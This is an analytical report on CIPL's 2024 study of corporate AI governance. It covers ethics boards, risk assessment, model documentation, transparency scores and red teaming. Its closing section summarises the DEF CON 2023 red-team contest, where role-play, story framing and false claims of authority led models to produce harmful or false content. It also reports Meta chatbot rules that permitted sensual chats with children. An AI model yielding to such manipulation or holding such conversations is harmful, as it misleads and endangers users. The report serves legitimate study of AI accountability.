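# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's 2024 report on building accountable AI programs

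## What the report is and how it was made

In February 2024 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank that works on privacy and data policy, published *Building Accountable AI Programs*, a report on how companies govern their own use of artificial intelligence. CIPL interviewed 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Mastercard, about the committees, rules, tests and courses they use to try to keep AI systems from doing harm. It then sorted the answers under the seven headings of a framework it had first developed for data privacy. Companies that are just starting such a program can use the report as a handbook. CIPL also means it as a contribution to the debate over how governments should regulate AI. CIPL has firm views on that subject, and its members have an interest in the outcome.

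### CIPL and its backers

CIPL says that a group of leading companies and the law firm Hunton founded it in 2001. When it released the report on 21 February 2024, CIPL was still part of the firm, by then called Hunton Andrews Kurth, and received financial support from the firm and 90 member companies. CIPL's membership page that year gave the figure as "85 plus", counting project participants as well as members. CIPL advertises membership as "a direct pathway to influence global data policy", and members take part in its projects, white papers, workshops and meetings with regulators.

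### Organizational accountability

CIPL promotes organizational accountability, the idea that an organization should put internal measures in place to meet its obligations and be able to show that those measures work. A company that checks its hiring software for bias but keeps no record of the checks meets only the first part of this definition. In *Getting Practical on Organizational Accountability* (2020), CIPL names a data protection authority, a business partner and an investor as examples of who might ask for proof. In an infographic that accompanies its work on privacy, *What Good and Effective Data Privacy Accountability Looks Like*, CIPL goes further and asks companies to demonstrate that their controls are effective as well as that they exist.

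CIPL traces the idea of accountability to American law on corporate conduct. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits companies from bribing foreign officials and requires those with listed shares to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, makes executives vouch for their companies' financial controls. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Organizational Accountability in U.S. Law* summarizes a CIPL white paper that examines both statutes and a 2012 guide to the bribery law from the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The white paper concludes that these precedents support writing accountability into any new federal privacy law. Data protection regulators had by then adopted the same approach, and many privacy laws now require a company to run its own compliance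 program and produce evidence of it on demand.

In 2018 CIPL divided accountability into seven elements, according to IAPP's *The Age of Accountability*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. CIPL began to promote accountability for AI in the same year. The framework won some official approval: Commissioner Wilson of the US Federal Trade Commission recommended in a speech that companies evaluate their privacy programs against it. The seven elements, each with an example that CIPL collected for the 2024 report, are these:

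- Leadership and oversight: the chief executive of a digital communications company held open meetings for all staff on the value and risks of AI governance while the company was building its program.
- Risk assessment: several organizations keep a central inventory of their AI products, which reminds teams when the next assessment of each product is due.
- Policies and procedures: many organizations rewrote their contracts with suppliers to reflect their own principles for responsible AI.
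- Transparency: a web platform lets users see why an algorithm showed them a particular advertisement, and change their settings.
- Training and awareness: a software company awards certificates and badges to employees who spread knowledge of AI in their own business units.
- Monitoring and verification: volunteers at a telecommunications company review whether their business units have followed the AI governance procedures.
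- Response and enforcement: one organization automatically gives high priority to customer complaints that involve AI.

The elements form a loop. Leaders set the aims, risk assessment shows where controls need to be strict, policies and training put the controls into daily practice, monitoring finds failures, and enforcement corrects them. The higher the potential harm, the more CIPL says an organization must do under each element. Nothing in this scheme is specific to AI, which is part of its appeal to companies that already run similar privacy programs. CIPL (2025) still uses the same seven elements for both personal data and AI.

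### The participants and the interviews

CIPL had already used this method for a 2020 report on data privacy, when it worked with 17 organizations and sorted their practices under the same seven elements. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Releases Report on Effective Data Privacy Accountability* (2020), that report has 46 case studies, and the 17 participants included a university and two small or medium-sized enterprises. Five of the participants (Accenture, Cisco, Google, Mastercard and Vodafone) also took part in the AI project.

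For the new report CIPL chose 20 organizations that, in its judgment, had demonstrated a commitment to accountable and ethical practices in AI. It names 18:

- the technology companies Cisco, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and SAP;
- eBay, Mastercard, PayPal and the technology investor Prosus;
- the telecommunications operators Telefonica and Vodafone;
- Dun & Bradstreet and RELX Group, which sell data and analysis;
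- the consultancy Accenture, the drug maker AstraZeneca and the identity-verification company Onfido;
- BBB National Programs, a non-profit body that runs self-regulation schemes for industry.

CIPL describes the 20 participants as varied in size and sector, though it also notes that nearly all of them are global enterprises. The list of participants does not identify which are CIPL members, so it does not establish that all 20 are. CIPL also does not explain how it measured commitment or how many organizations it approached. Because it looked for programs that were "mature or rapidly advancing", the sample can show what committed companies report doing, but not what ordinary companies do.

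CIPL gathered its information through extensive one-on-one interviews in which the organizations described their AI governance. It supplemented these with written material that was public or came directly from the organizations, then mapped each practice to one of the seven elements. CIPL reports that many of the organizations joined largely for the workshops, where participants compared their practices and heard from CIPL about emerging trends.

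### What CIPL wanted the project to do

CIPL had five objectives for the report. It wanted to provide "concrete empirical evidence" that governance on the accountability model is "demonstrable, enforceable, and effective", and to share the practices of leading global organizations across all seven elements. It also wanted to build worldwide consensus on how accountability can foster responsible AI, to promote accountability to companies as a business strategy that goes beyond obeying the law, and to inform the debate on how governments should regulate AI and enforce the rules.

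Only the first objective concerns evidence, and it assumes the answer, since CIPL set out to show that such governance works. Four months earlier, in *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023), CIPL had urged lawmakers to make demonstrable accountability a central element of AI regulation and had listed rewards that governments might offer for it. A company with a certified program might receive a smaller fine after a violation, have more freedom to develop and deploy AI models, or qualify for public contracts. These proposals are easier to defend if well-known companies already run such programs and can describe them in detail. In her foreword to the 2024 report, CIPL's president, Bojana Bellamy, says she hopes it will inspire lawmakers and regulators to create such incentives.

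### Findings and case studies

The report has three parts: ten general findings, 37 short case studies and an appendix of practices. In the findings, CIPL describes what the participants had in common. They treat accountable AI as a business priority and an investment that will bring benefits later, and they think it depends on visible support from senior leaders. They welcome guidance from regulators, and they assess the risk of each use of AI rather than of the technology in general. They struggle to agree on terms, including the meaning of "AI". Most are adapting existing compliance structures to generative AI instead of building new ones. They staff their governance teams from several disciplines, compare notes with their peers, and regard the work as unfinished.

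Six of these ten findings closely follow the trends in CIPL's 2020 privacy report. Both reports include accountability as a business driver, its commercial benefits, the tone that leaders set, the focus on risk, the usefulness of CIPL's own framework, and the description of accountability as a continuing journey. One innocent explanation for the overlap is that many companies gave AI governance to the privacy teams that had built the earlier programs. The interviewer may also have started with these categories in mind. The other four findings, on regulators' guidance, terminology, generative AI and mixed teams, have no close equivalent in the 2020 report.

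The case studies are more concrete, but few of them are traceable. Only four of the 37 name the organizations involved:

- Case study 18 describes a program in which Meta and Accenture invited other organizations to test a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Case study 24 concerns Google's annual progress report on its AI principles.
- Case study 34 covers a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where participants tried to make leading language models misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic, which CIPL lists among the companies that opened their models, are not among the 18 named interviewees.
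- Case study 35 presents a set of principles on AI in hiring from BBB National Programs.

The four case studies that name the organization all deal with activities that were already public. The other 33, which include nearly everything about how companies organize themselves internally, give at most the organization's industry. Four of those 33 describe what "some", "several" or "many" organizations do, so they are closer to summaries than to cases. Readers can sometimes guess which organization a case study describes, but not with certainty. For example, two case studies concern "a pharmaceutical organization", and AstraZeneca is the only drug maker among the named participants, but the organization could also be one of the two unnamed participants.

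### How much of the list was new

The appendix condenses the material into one-line entries under the seven elements. CIPL calls it a comprehensive list in one place and a sample in another, and does not say how many organizations follow each practice. CIPL had published two similar lists before, one as an annex to the *Ten Recommendations* of October 2023 and the other at the end of *Hard Issues and Practical Solutions* (2020), a report on AI and data protection. The 2020 list gathers practices that companies had offered at roundtables.

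By our count, the 2024 appendix has 80 entries, the 2023 annex has 60 and the 2020 appendix has 67. The table shows how many of the 80 have a counterpart in each older list. A counterpart is an entry that describes substantially the same measure under the same element, even if the wording differs. If CIPL later split an older entry in two, both newer entries can match it.

| Element | Case studies, 2024 | Practices, 2024 | With a counterpart in 2023 | With a counterpart in 2020 |
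|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and oversight | 10 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Risk assessment | 9 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Policies and procedures | 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| Transparency | 6 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Training and awareness | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring and verification | 3 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Response and enforcement | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 80 | 56 | 38 |

Some of the matches require judgment. In 2020 and 2023 CIPL listed human understanding of the business and processes that use AI. In 2024 it listed "identifying and understanding which business functions are using AI", which is closer to taking an inventory. The table treats the two as the same practice. Counting matches across different elements as well raises the 2023 figure to about 60 and the 2020 figure to between 41 and 45. For example, the advice that people who contest an AI decision should reach "a human, not … a bot" appears under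 monitoring in 2020 and under response in 2023 and 2024, in almost the same words each time.

All but three of the 60 entries in the 2023 annex reappear in the 2024 report. The exceptions are an entry on federated learning, a technique for training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, and two general remarks on opening up the "black box".

That leaves 24 entries with no counterpart under the same element in 2023. They include glossaries of AI terms, rules for employees' use of generative AI, a central store of risk assessments, links between ethics training and pay, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Five of the 24 repeat another entry in the same appendix under a second heading, so the number of distinct additions is closer to 19. For instance, review by an ethics board appears under leadership, risk assessment and policies.

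CIPL had already printed 38 of the practices in February 2020, so the interviews cannot be their original source, although participants may well have confirmed that they use them. The origin of the 18 that first appear in October 2023 is less clear. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Files Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), CIPL launched its research on AI accountability programs in 2023 and intended to publish the results that year. The October annex may therefore already contain material from the interviews, which could explain its overlap with the 2024 appendix. CIPL names the *Ten Recommendations* among the works on which the 2024 report builds, but it does not identify the source of each entry.

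The appendix is best read as a running inventory of practices that CIPL has revised since 2020. It is a weak guide to what 20 particular companies were doing in 2023. The anonymous case studies are a better source for that, because they at least link practices to organizations that used them.

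## Ethics boards and impact assessments

CIPL's case studies on leadership and risk assessment describe in some detail how companies decide whether to use an AI system. The two most important practices are AI impact assessments and AI ethics boards. An impact assessment is a structured review of the possible harms and benefits of one use of AI, which staff carry out before the system goes into service and repeat while it runs. An ethics board, inside or outside the company, reviews risky uses and can approve, suspend or stop them. The assessment comes first, and its result usually determines whether the project goes to the board.

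### How a company approves a use of AI

No case study follows one system through the whole approval process that CIPL describes. Case study 9 comes closest. In it, the human resources (HR) team of an unnamed organization uses an AI tool to filter résumés. The HR team makes the initial risk assessment itself, to establish that the tool is safe and suitable for hiring. It also audits the results, checking whether the tool picked the résumés that human recruiters would have picked. The case study ends there, but the general procedure would take the filter through seven steps:

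1. Scoping: the team establishes whether the tool counts as AI under the company's own definition, and what problem it is meant to solve. Engineers may define AI more precisely than marketing or policy staff do, so two departments can reach different answers about the same tool. A filter that only searches for keywords might escape the process at this point.
2. Triage: the team sorts the use into high, limited or low risk, which determines how thorough the assessment must be. CIPL names employment as a high-risk area, so the filter needs a full assessment.
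3. Rating: the team estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and weighs the harms against the benefits. The filter saves recruiters time, but it may reject qualified applicants because of their age, sex or ethnicity.
4. Mitigation: the team chooses safeguards, such as human oversight, audit trails or limits on how staff may use the tool. The HR team might require a recruiter to check the filter's choices.
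5. Residual risk: the team rates likelihood and severity again, this time taking the safeguards into account.
6. Referral: if the residual risk is still high, the team sends the case to the ethics board.
7. Decision: the board approves the filter, stops it, or suspends it until the HR team has added further safeguards.

Many organizations repeat the assessment at several points in a system's life and require a new one for each new use. If the HR team later wanted to use the same tool to rank employees for promotion, it would need a new assessment.

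The HR team's audit also has a weakness, because agreement with human recruiters shows only that the tool imitates them. If the recruiters tend to pass over older applicants, a tool that does the same will do well in the audit.

### Residual risk and the route to the board

CIPL offers a matrix for rating risk, adapted from one by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. Severity and likelihood are each rated high or low, so every use of AI falls into one of four cells. The matrix does not set thresholds for "high" or show which cells require referral.

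The accompanying text gives two different rules for when a company should refer a use to a higher body. Under the first, it should do so if the likelihood "and/or" the severity of harm remains high after safeguards, which covers three of the four cells. Under the second, referral is for uses that are "high-risk despite mitigations", which leaves the assessor to decide whether a severe but unlikely harm qualifies.

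The résumé filter shows how much a risk rating depends on the assessor's opinion of the safeguards. Suppose severity and likelihood are both high without safeguards, and the HR team then has recruiters check the tool's work. The ratings below are illustrative.

| What the HR team believes about the check | Residual severity | Residual likelihood | Does the case reach the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
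| Recruiters read only the résumés that the tool selects, so they never see its mistaken rejections | High | High | Yes |
| Recruiters sample the rejected résumés and catch most mistakes | High | Low | Yes under the "and/or" rule, perhaps not under the other |
| Recruiters catch nearly every mistake before an applicant loses anything | Low | Low | No |

The tool is the same in all three rows, and only the HR team's view of its recruiters changes. CIPL cites a distinction in Colorado's privacy rules that would help an assessor here. Under those rules, a human is involved in an automated decision only if that person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to influence the outcome. Merely looking over the output is not enough. An HR team could describe either arrangement as human oversight on its assessment form, and it has a reason to count a quick look as oversight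 because it wants to use the tool. If it does, the case never reaches the board.

### The three lines of defense

Many participants try to guard against this problem with the three lines of defense, a division of duties that companies already use in other kinds of risk management. The first line is the people who work directly with an AI system. They assess its risks and check its performance daily. The second line is the AI governance team, which monitors whether the first line follows company policy, keeps track of the risk assessments and reports to senior leaders. The third line is internal audit, which periodically evaluates the work of the other two.

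In case study 9, the HR team is the first of the three lines, so its double role as assessor and auditor is normal in this model. The other two lines have to provide the protection, and how well they do so depends on what they examine. A governance team that only tracks assessments will see that the HR team completed one on time. To catch an optimistic rating, it must reopen the assessment and ask how many rejected résumés the recruiters read. Internal auditors could ask the same question, but their reviews are periodic, and the filter may have rejected thousands of applicants before the next one.

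Case study 12 describes a stronger second line, a program management team that a technology company created to oversee its AI products. No product can launch without a risk assessment and the team's review. The team also oversees any safeguards a product needs. Developers therefore cannot settle the residual risk by themselves. CIPL calls the company's product pipeline "massive" but does not say how large the team is or how often it holds up a launch.

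### Who leads an internal board

Most of the boards CIPL found are internal councils with members from several departments. CIPL sees no single right way to set one up, and three of its case studies show how differently companies assign the lead.

In case study 3, a digital communications company put its engineering representative in charge of a committee that also includes privacy, legal and intellectual property staff. Senior leaders saw engineering as the first line of defense and wanted the committee to give its expertise proper weight. Engineers know how a system behaves and can change it. But this company let the people who run its systems also lead the checking, which the three-lines model assigns to a separate group.

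At the computer and information technology company in case study 4, AI researchers proposed an ethics board and invited the privacy team to lead it because that team had experience with governance frameworks, risk and new regulation. Privacy staff usually have less at stake in a product's launch than its developers do. But some organizations told CIPL that privacy teams may lack the expertise to deal alone with subjects such as cybersecurity, online safety and content moderation.

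In case study 5, senior members of a pharmaceutical organization's research and development team and its AI enterprise team jointly chair an AI Resolutions Board. They recruited members from the technical, commercial, governance, risk and data functions. Neither team can set the agenda alone, but both seem to come from the side of the company that develops and uses AI, while the risk and governance staff are ordinary members.

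The three case studies describe who sits on each board but give almost no detail about its work. They do not include how many cases a board has heard, what happens when members disagree with the chair, or whether an executive can overrule a decision. Readers therefore cannot use them to judge which arrangement works best.

### Internal and external boards

Companies gave CIPL five reasons for starting with an internal board:

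- Employees know the company's business and culture, and are well placed to identify its particular ethical problems.
- The company can adapt the board to its own needs and industry.
- The board can still bring in outside consultants when it needs them.
- The company keeps greater control over how it develops its AI practices, because the board includes all the relevant branches.
- Members can speak frankly without exposing trade secrets or other sensitive information to outsiders.

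The first two are reasons to expect better decisions. Control is more ambiguous, since a company can more easily ignore a board it controls. Confidentiality is a real concern, but companies already share secrets with outside lawyers and auditors who have a duty to protect them. Consultants are only a partial substitute for independent members, because the company decides when to call them and what to ask.

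Many participants also thought it was too early for external review and wanted to finish their internal policies and procedures first. Waiting means that outsiders review the rules after the company has settled them, when their criticism is hardest to act on.

The main argument for an external board is its independence, since its members do not depend on the company for their careers. They may also notice harms to people whom no department represents. Some participants had set up such boards or planned to. In case study 7, a company that supplies AI to other businesses formed an advisory board for one of its regions, with members from universities, industry and non-profit organizations. Case study 8 describes boards that sometimes include members of the public who applied to join. The members often discuss set topics or case studies with senior executives. These boards give advice, and CIPL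 does not describe any as having the power to block a project.

Organizations with established internal boards named four conditions for success: a defined scope for the board, clear routes for employees to bring cases to it, enough training for employees to recognize a case, and the authority to make decisions that matter. Authority is the hardest of these to judge from outside, and CIPL describes it inconsistently. In one place the boards provide "relevant guidance", and in another they approve or deny applications. CIPL's *How to Build Accountable AI Programs: Leadership and Oversight Guide* (2025) is devoted to this element of its framework.

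### Assessments in practice

In case study 17, the quickest kind of assessment, an organization programmed a chatbot that asks employees 11 questions about a planned use of AI. The questions are based on the risks that the organization's AI principles cover, and employees then receive recommendations for reducing those risks. Busy teams are more likely to complete an assessment if it is short. However, this approach relies on teams to recognize problems in their own projects, and CIPL does not say whether anyone checks their answers.

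In case study 16, a pharmaceutical organization lets employees skip the formal assessment if they work in an internal sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. They may use generative AI there to draft slides, test products or search for new drug molecules, but not for work that affects people outside the company, such as a chatbot that gives patients information about medicines. The exemption is sensible for early experiments, because a poor suggestion for a molecule harms nobody until someone acts on it. But a molecule that AI suggested in the sandbox may eventually reach patients, and the case study does not explain when the company would assess the tool that produced it.

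Case study 14 is the clearest example of a company delaying a release. The company's developers were building an AI feature that replaces the background in video calls, and early research showed that it worked badly for certain hair textures and styles, especially in some lighting. The company held the feature back until it had retrained the model on more representative data. This is good evidence that testing can change a product, but the case study does not mention an ethics board, and engineers could fix the problem without giving up the product.

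No case study describes a board that refused a project. The appendix's section on training recommends sharing information about uses of AI whose risks a company has reduced or whose deployment it has halted, so some participant may have halted a project, but CIPL gives no example. Refusals may be missing because companies are reluctant to discuss abandoned products, or because teams drop weak proposals before they reach the board. A good board may also obtain changes early enough that it seldom has to refuse. But a board that approves everything would leave the same record, so the case studies are not evidence that these boards have used their power to stop a project.

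### The later record at Meta and Microsoft

More evidence has since become available about two of the named participants, Meta and Microsoft, from leaked documents in Meta's case and from the company itself in Microsoft's.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These reviews cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content, and apply to all kinds of product changes, including algorithm updates. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. According to internal documents, a product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human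 review is no longer the default, and the product team usually decides whether to request it.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. Participants had told CIPL they wanted something close to this, with more automation but human judgment for complex and high-risk uses. The documents that Allyn and Bond saw, however, show that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

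Former employees disagreed about the plan. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people oversaw it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had missed significant risks. His objection applies equally to the HR team and its résumé filter, because in both cases the people who want to use a system also judge how dangerous it is.

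An August 2025 Reuters report raises a different doubt, about the value of having many departments approve a decision. Reuters had obtained Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots may say. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, published by Global News, which carried the story. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

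Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta had removed them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages that Reuters had questioned remained in place. Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

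The approvals do not show how carefully each person read the rules, or whether a board ever discussed them. Still, the group had much the same mix of expertise that CIPL recommends for an ethics board, and it approved passages that the company disowned after a journalist asked about them, so having a wide range of members does not guarantee that any of them will object.

Microsoft has published more about its reviews than most companies. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a program for "Sensitive Uses" of AI, which has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. A case qualifies if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

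These criteria concern what a system could do to people and, unlike CIPL's referral rule, do not require a prior judgment that the risk remains high after safeguards. A résumé filter would appear to qualify however confident its developers are in their safeguards, because it affects people's opportunities in life. Microsoft also automates part of its wider review of generative AI, which handled nearly 2,500 cases in the same 12 months. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system then directs them to the relevant requirements. Factual questions leave less room for optimism than asking employees to rate their own projects, although someone still has to check the answers. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to the process.

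Microsoft breaks the 450 cases down by type of technology and customer. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous functions, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. The breakdown does not cover outcomes, such as how many cases the reviewers rejected or sent back. Two products that went through the review, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, both reached users after their developers had added safeguards. Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. Copilot Health went first to selected adults in the United States.

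Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. It can also limit some uses before a specific case arises. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its entry in a transparency scheme on the OECD's website, describes "restricted uses" whose development or deployment is subject to specific limits set by the company's Office of Responsible AI.

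## Model documentation, red teaming and staff training

Ethics boards and impact assessments depend on the information that reaches them. CIPL's participants use model documentation to record how a model behaves, red teaming to look for failures its developers missed, and staff training to help employees recognize problems. Outsiders can check some of the documentation and a few red-teaming events because they are public, but training is much harder for them to observe.

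### Model cards and layered transparency

A model card is a short document that states what an AI model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). CIPL also expects a card or similar document to explain how the developer built the model and summarize the training data.

Cards matter most to people who use a model someone else built. Suppose the HR team in case study 9 had bought its résumé filter from a supplier. A useful card would state which jobs the filter was designed for, which languages it handles, and how often it rejects qualified applicants in each age group. If the card gave only an overall accuracy figure, the team would have to run its own tests or trust the supplier. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, likewise warns that without adequate documentation,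 the burden of assessing risk shifts from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

CIPL found that organizations adjust their disclosures to the audience, an approach it calls layered transparency:

- Consumers and other end users learn when a company is using AI, what the model can and cannot do, whether the company keeps their data, and how to appeal against an output. One technology company built such information into its chatbot, so users can ask the chatbot how the service works (case study 23).
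- Business customers may receive more technical model cards. Some suppliers also write their AI principles into their contracts.
- Regulators expect detailed technical records of how a company complies with the law.

Companies have good reasons to vary the detail by audience. In case study 26, a financial services organization uses visualizations to explain its fraud models because too much detail would help criminals evade them. But layering also lets the company decide what each audience needs to know, and someone who reads the plain-language card may be unable to find out what it omits.

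CIPL describes most participants' transparency to regulators as "mostly reactive", meaning they supplied information when a regulator asked. It also notes that most had not yet faced an inquiry or investigation into their AI practices, so few can have tested whether their records would satisfy one. Reactive disclosure is compatible with CIPL's idea of accountability, which does not require a company to publish its proof, but its weakness is that a regulator cannot ask about a system it does not know about.

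Many participants also kept records of their assessments and decisions in case audits became compulsory, offered regulators their engineers' knowledge, and answered public consultations. Some joined regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

CIPL does not evaluate the documents. In case study 25, for example, an information technology organization records the type, origin and quality of its training data, but readers cannot tell how complete the records are or who has read them.

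### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have examined public documentation since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has disclosed a particular fact, such as the size of its training data.

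*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

Three of CIPL's named participants were among the 13. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Google scored 41 and Meta 31. (One passage of the paper gives Meta 28, but only 31 fits the published average.) Microsoft, also a CIPL participant, declined to take part. CIPL had selected all four for their commitment to accountable AI, but public disclosure by the three scored companies ranges from nearly complete to below average.

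The table compares the three scored companies on topics that CIPL expects a model card to cover. These topics only approximately match the index's categories, and the researchers counted any public disclosure, on a model card or elsewhere. Each figure is the percentage of indicators that the company met.

| Content of a model card | Category in the index | Google | IBM | Meta | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
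| How the model works | Model information | 0 | 100 | 75 | 38 |
| Training data | Data properties | 0 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Performance | Capabilities | 25 | 75 | 50 | 40 |
| Limitations | Risks | 20 | 100 | 20 | 32 |
| Intended uses | Acceptable use policy | 80 | 80 | 40 | 69 |

Companies are most open about what customers may do with a model and least open about the data used to build it. Having a model card is therefore weak evidence that a company is transparent. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

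Performance figures are also hard to verify. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot rule out that a model did well partly because it was trained on the answers. Companies published even less about risk. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and neither Google nor Meta was among them.

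Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for the pattern. Good capability results help sell a model, but a published list of risks might help someone sue its developer. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want such information before they take on a model's risks. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do.

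### Whether disclosure has declined

The average score in the previous edition, from May 2024, was 58. Google has since lost six points and Meta 29. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

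Other evidence suggests that some of the decline is real. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

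Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 to every model. All 24 concern pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten families of models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be downloaded. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between releases, rose in six and stayed level in seven.

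Meta's Llama fell from 10 points to 6, then rose to 8. Its first technical report named the sources of the training data and gave the share of each, but later reports gave only broader descriptions or categories. Google's Gemma scored 5, 5 and 4, a drop of only one point. The scores do not cover Llama 4 or Google's main Gemini models. Still, they show that a company can publish a document with every release and disclose less than before, which a checklist of practices like CIPL's would not detect.

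The 2025 index, published that December, appears to be the latest edition. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a paper from November 2026, still relies on it for the trend in company scores.

European law may change what companies publish. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to release a summary of their training data, and following a code of practice is one way to comply with the Act. Google and IBM signed the code and Meta did not, but all three must publish a summary. Wan and colleagues thought the code had come too late to affect the 2025 scores. But it gives outsiders a standard that the companies did not write themselves, and *MÖVE* already uses the code's requirements to assess model documentation.

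### Google's reports on its AI principles

A company can also report on its conduct as a whole, as Google does in its annual report on its AI principles (case study 24). The 2023 edition covered the research and development of Google's generative models. CIPL presents these reports as a way for Google to hold itself accountable to its principles.

Google revised those principles in February 2025, when it published its next annual report. The original 2018 principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the list and promised human oversight and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

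The revision shows a limit of this kind of report. Google writes both the principles and the account of how well it has followed them, so it can withdraw a commitment and still report full compliance the next year. Readers have to compare the new principles with the old ones to notice the change. Outsiders could also check a flat ban on weapons work more easily than a promise of appropriate oversight. The revision was public, however, and does not show that Google had broken the earlier pledge.

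### Red teaming before release

Red teams try to make a system fail or misbehave, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, revealing private data or insulting an ethnic group. CIPL describes a loop in which testers report what they find and developers fix the system before the company releases it. Some participants have their own red teams, and others hire consultants or outside networks.

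Fixing faults before release matters because a later fix may come after some users have been harmed. None of CIPL's case studies follows a red team's finding from testing to fix to release. In case study 14, a faulty video background was found in testing and fixed before release, but CIPL does not say that a red team found the fault. In case study 36, a technology company pays outside researchers to report security flaws and receives hundreds of reports a year. This is good evidence that the company's channel for security complaints works, though CIPL does not specify how many of the flaws involved AI.

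Case study 34, on the public DEF CON contest of August 2023, is the only one devoted to red teaming. CIPL counts eight participating companies in the case study and nine in its section on transparency, although the footnotes in both places list the same nine. The Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* probably explains the discrepancy. It lists eight companies that built the models (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI) and adds that Microsoft also participated.

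Of the companies involved in the DEF CON contest, only Google, Meta and Microsoft are among CIPL's named participants, so the example reveals little about how CIPL's sample uses red teaming. CIPL may have chosen it because company tests are usually private. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviews six exercises including the DEF CON contest, also had to rely on public reports and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

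### The results of the DEF CON contest

The results of the DEF CON 31 red team challenge were still pending when CIPL published its report in February 2024. The organizers released them later that year, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces their summary. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

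The most successful attacks resembled ordinary use. Participants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or posed as authorities on a subject until the model agreed with something false. The organizers concluded that innocent users could mislead a model in the same way by revealing what they hoped to hear. They also found that the models generally did not push aggressive users toward more extreme views. A model's answer was usually about as harmful as the question, which could still reinforce the user's existing beliefs.

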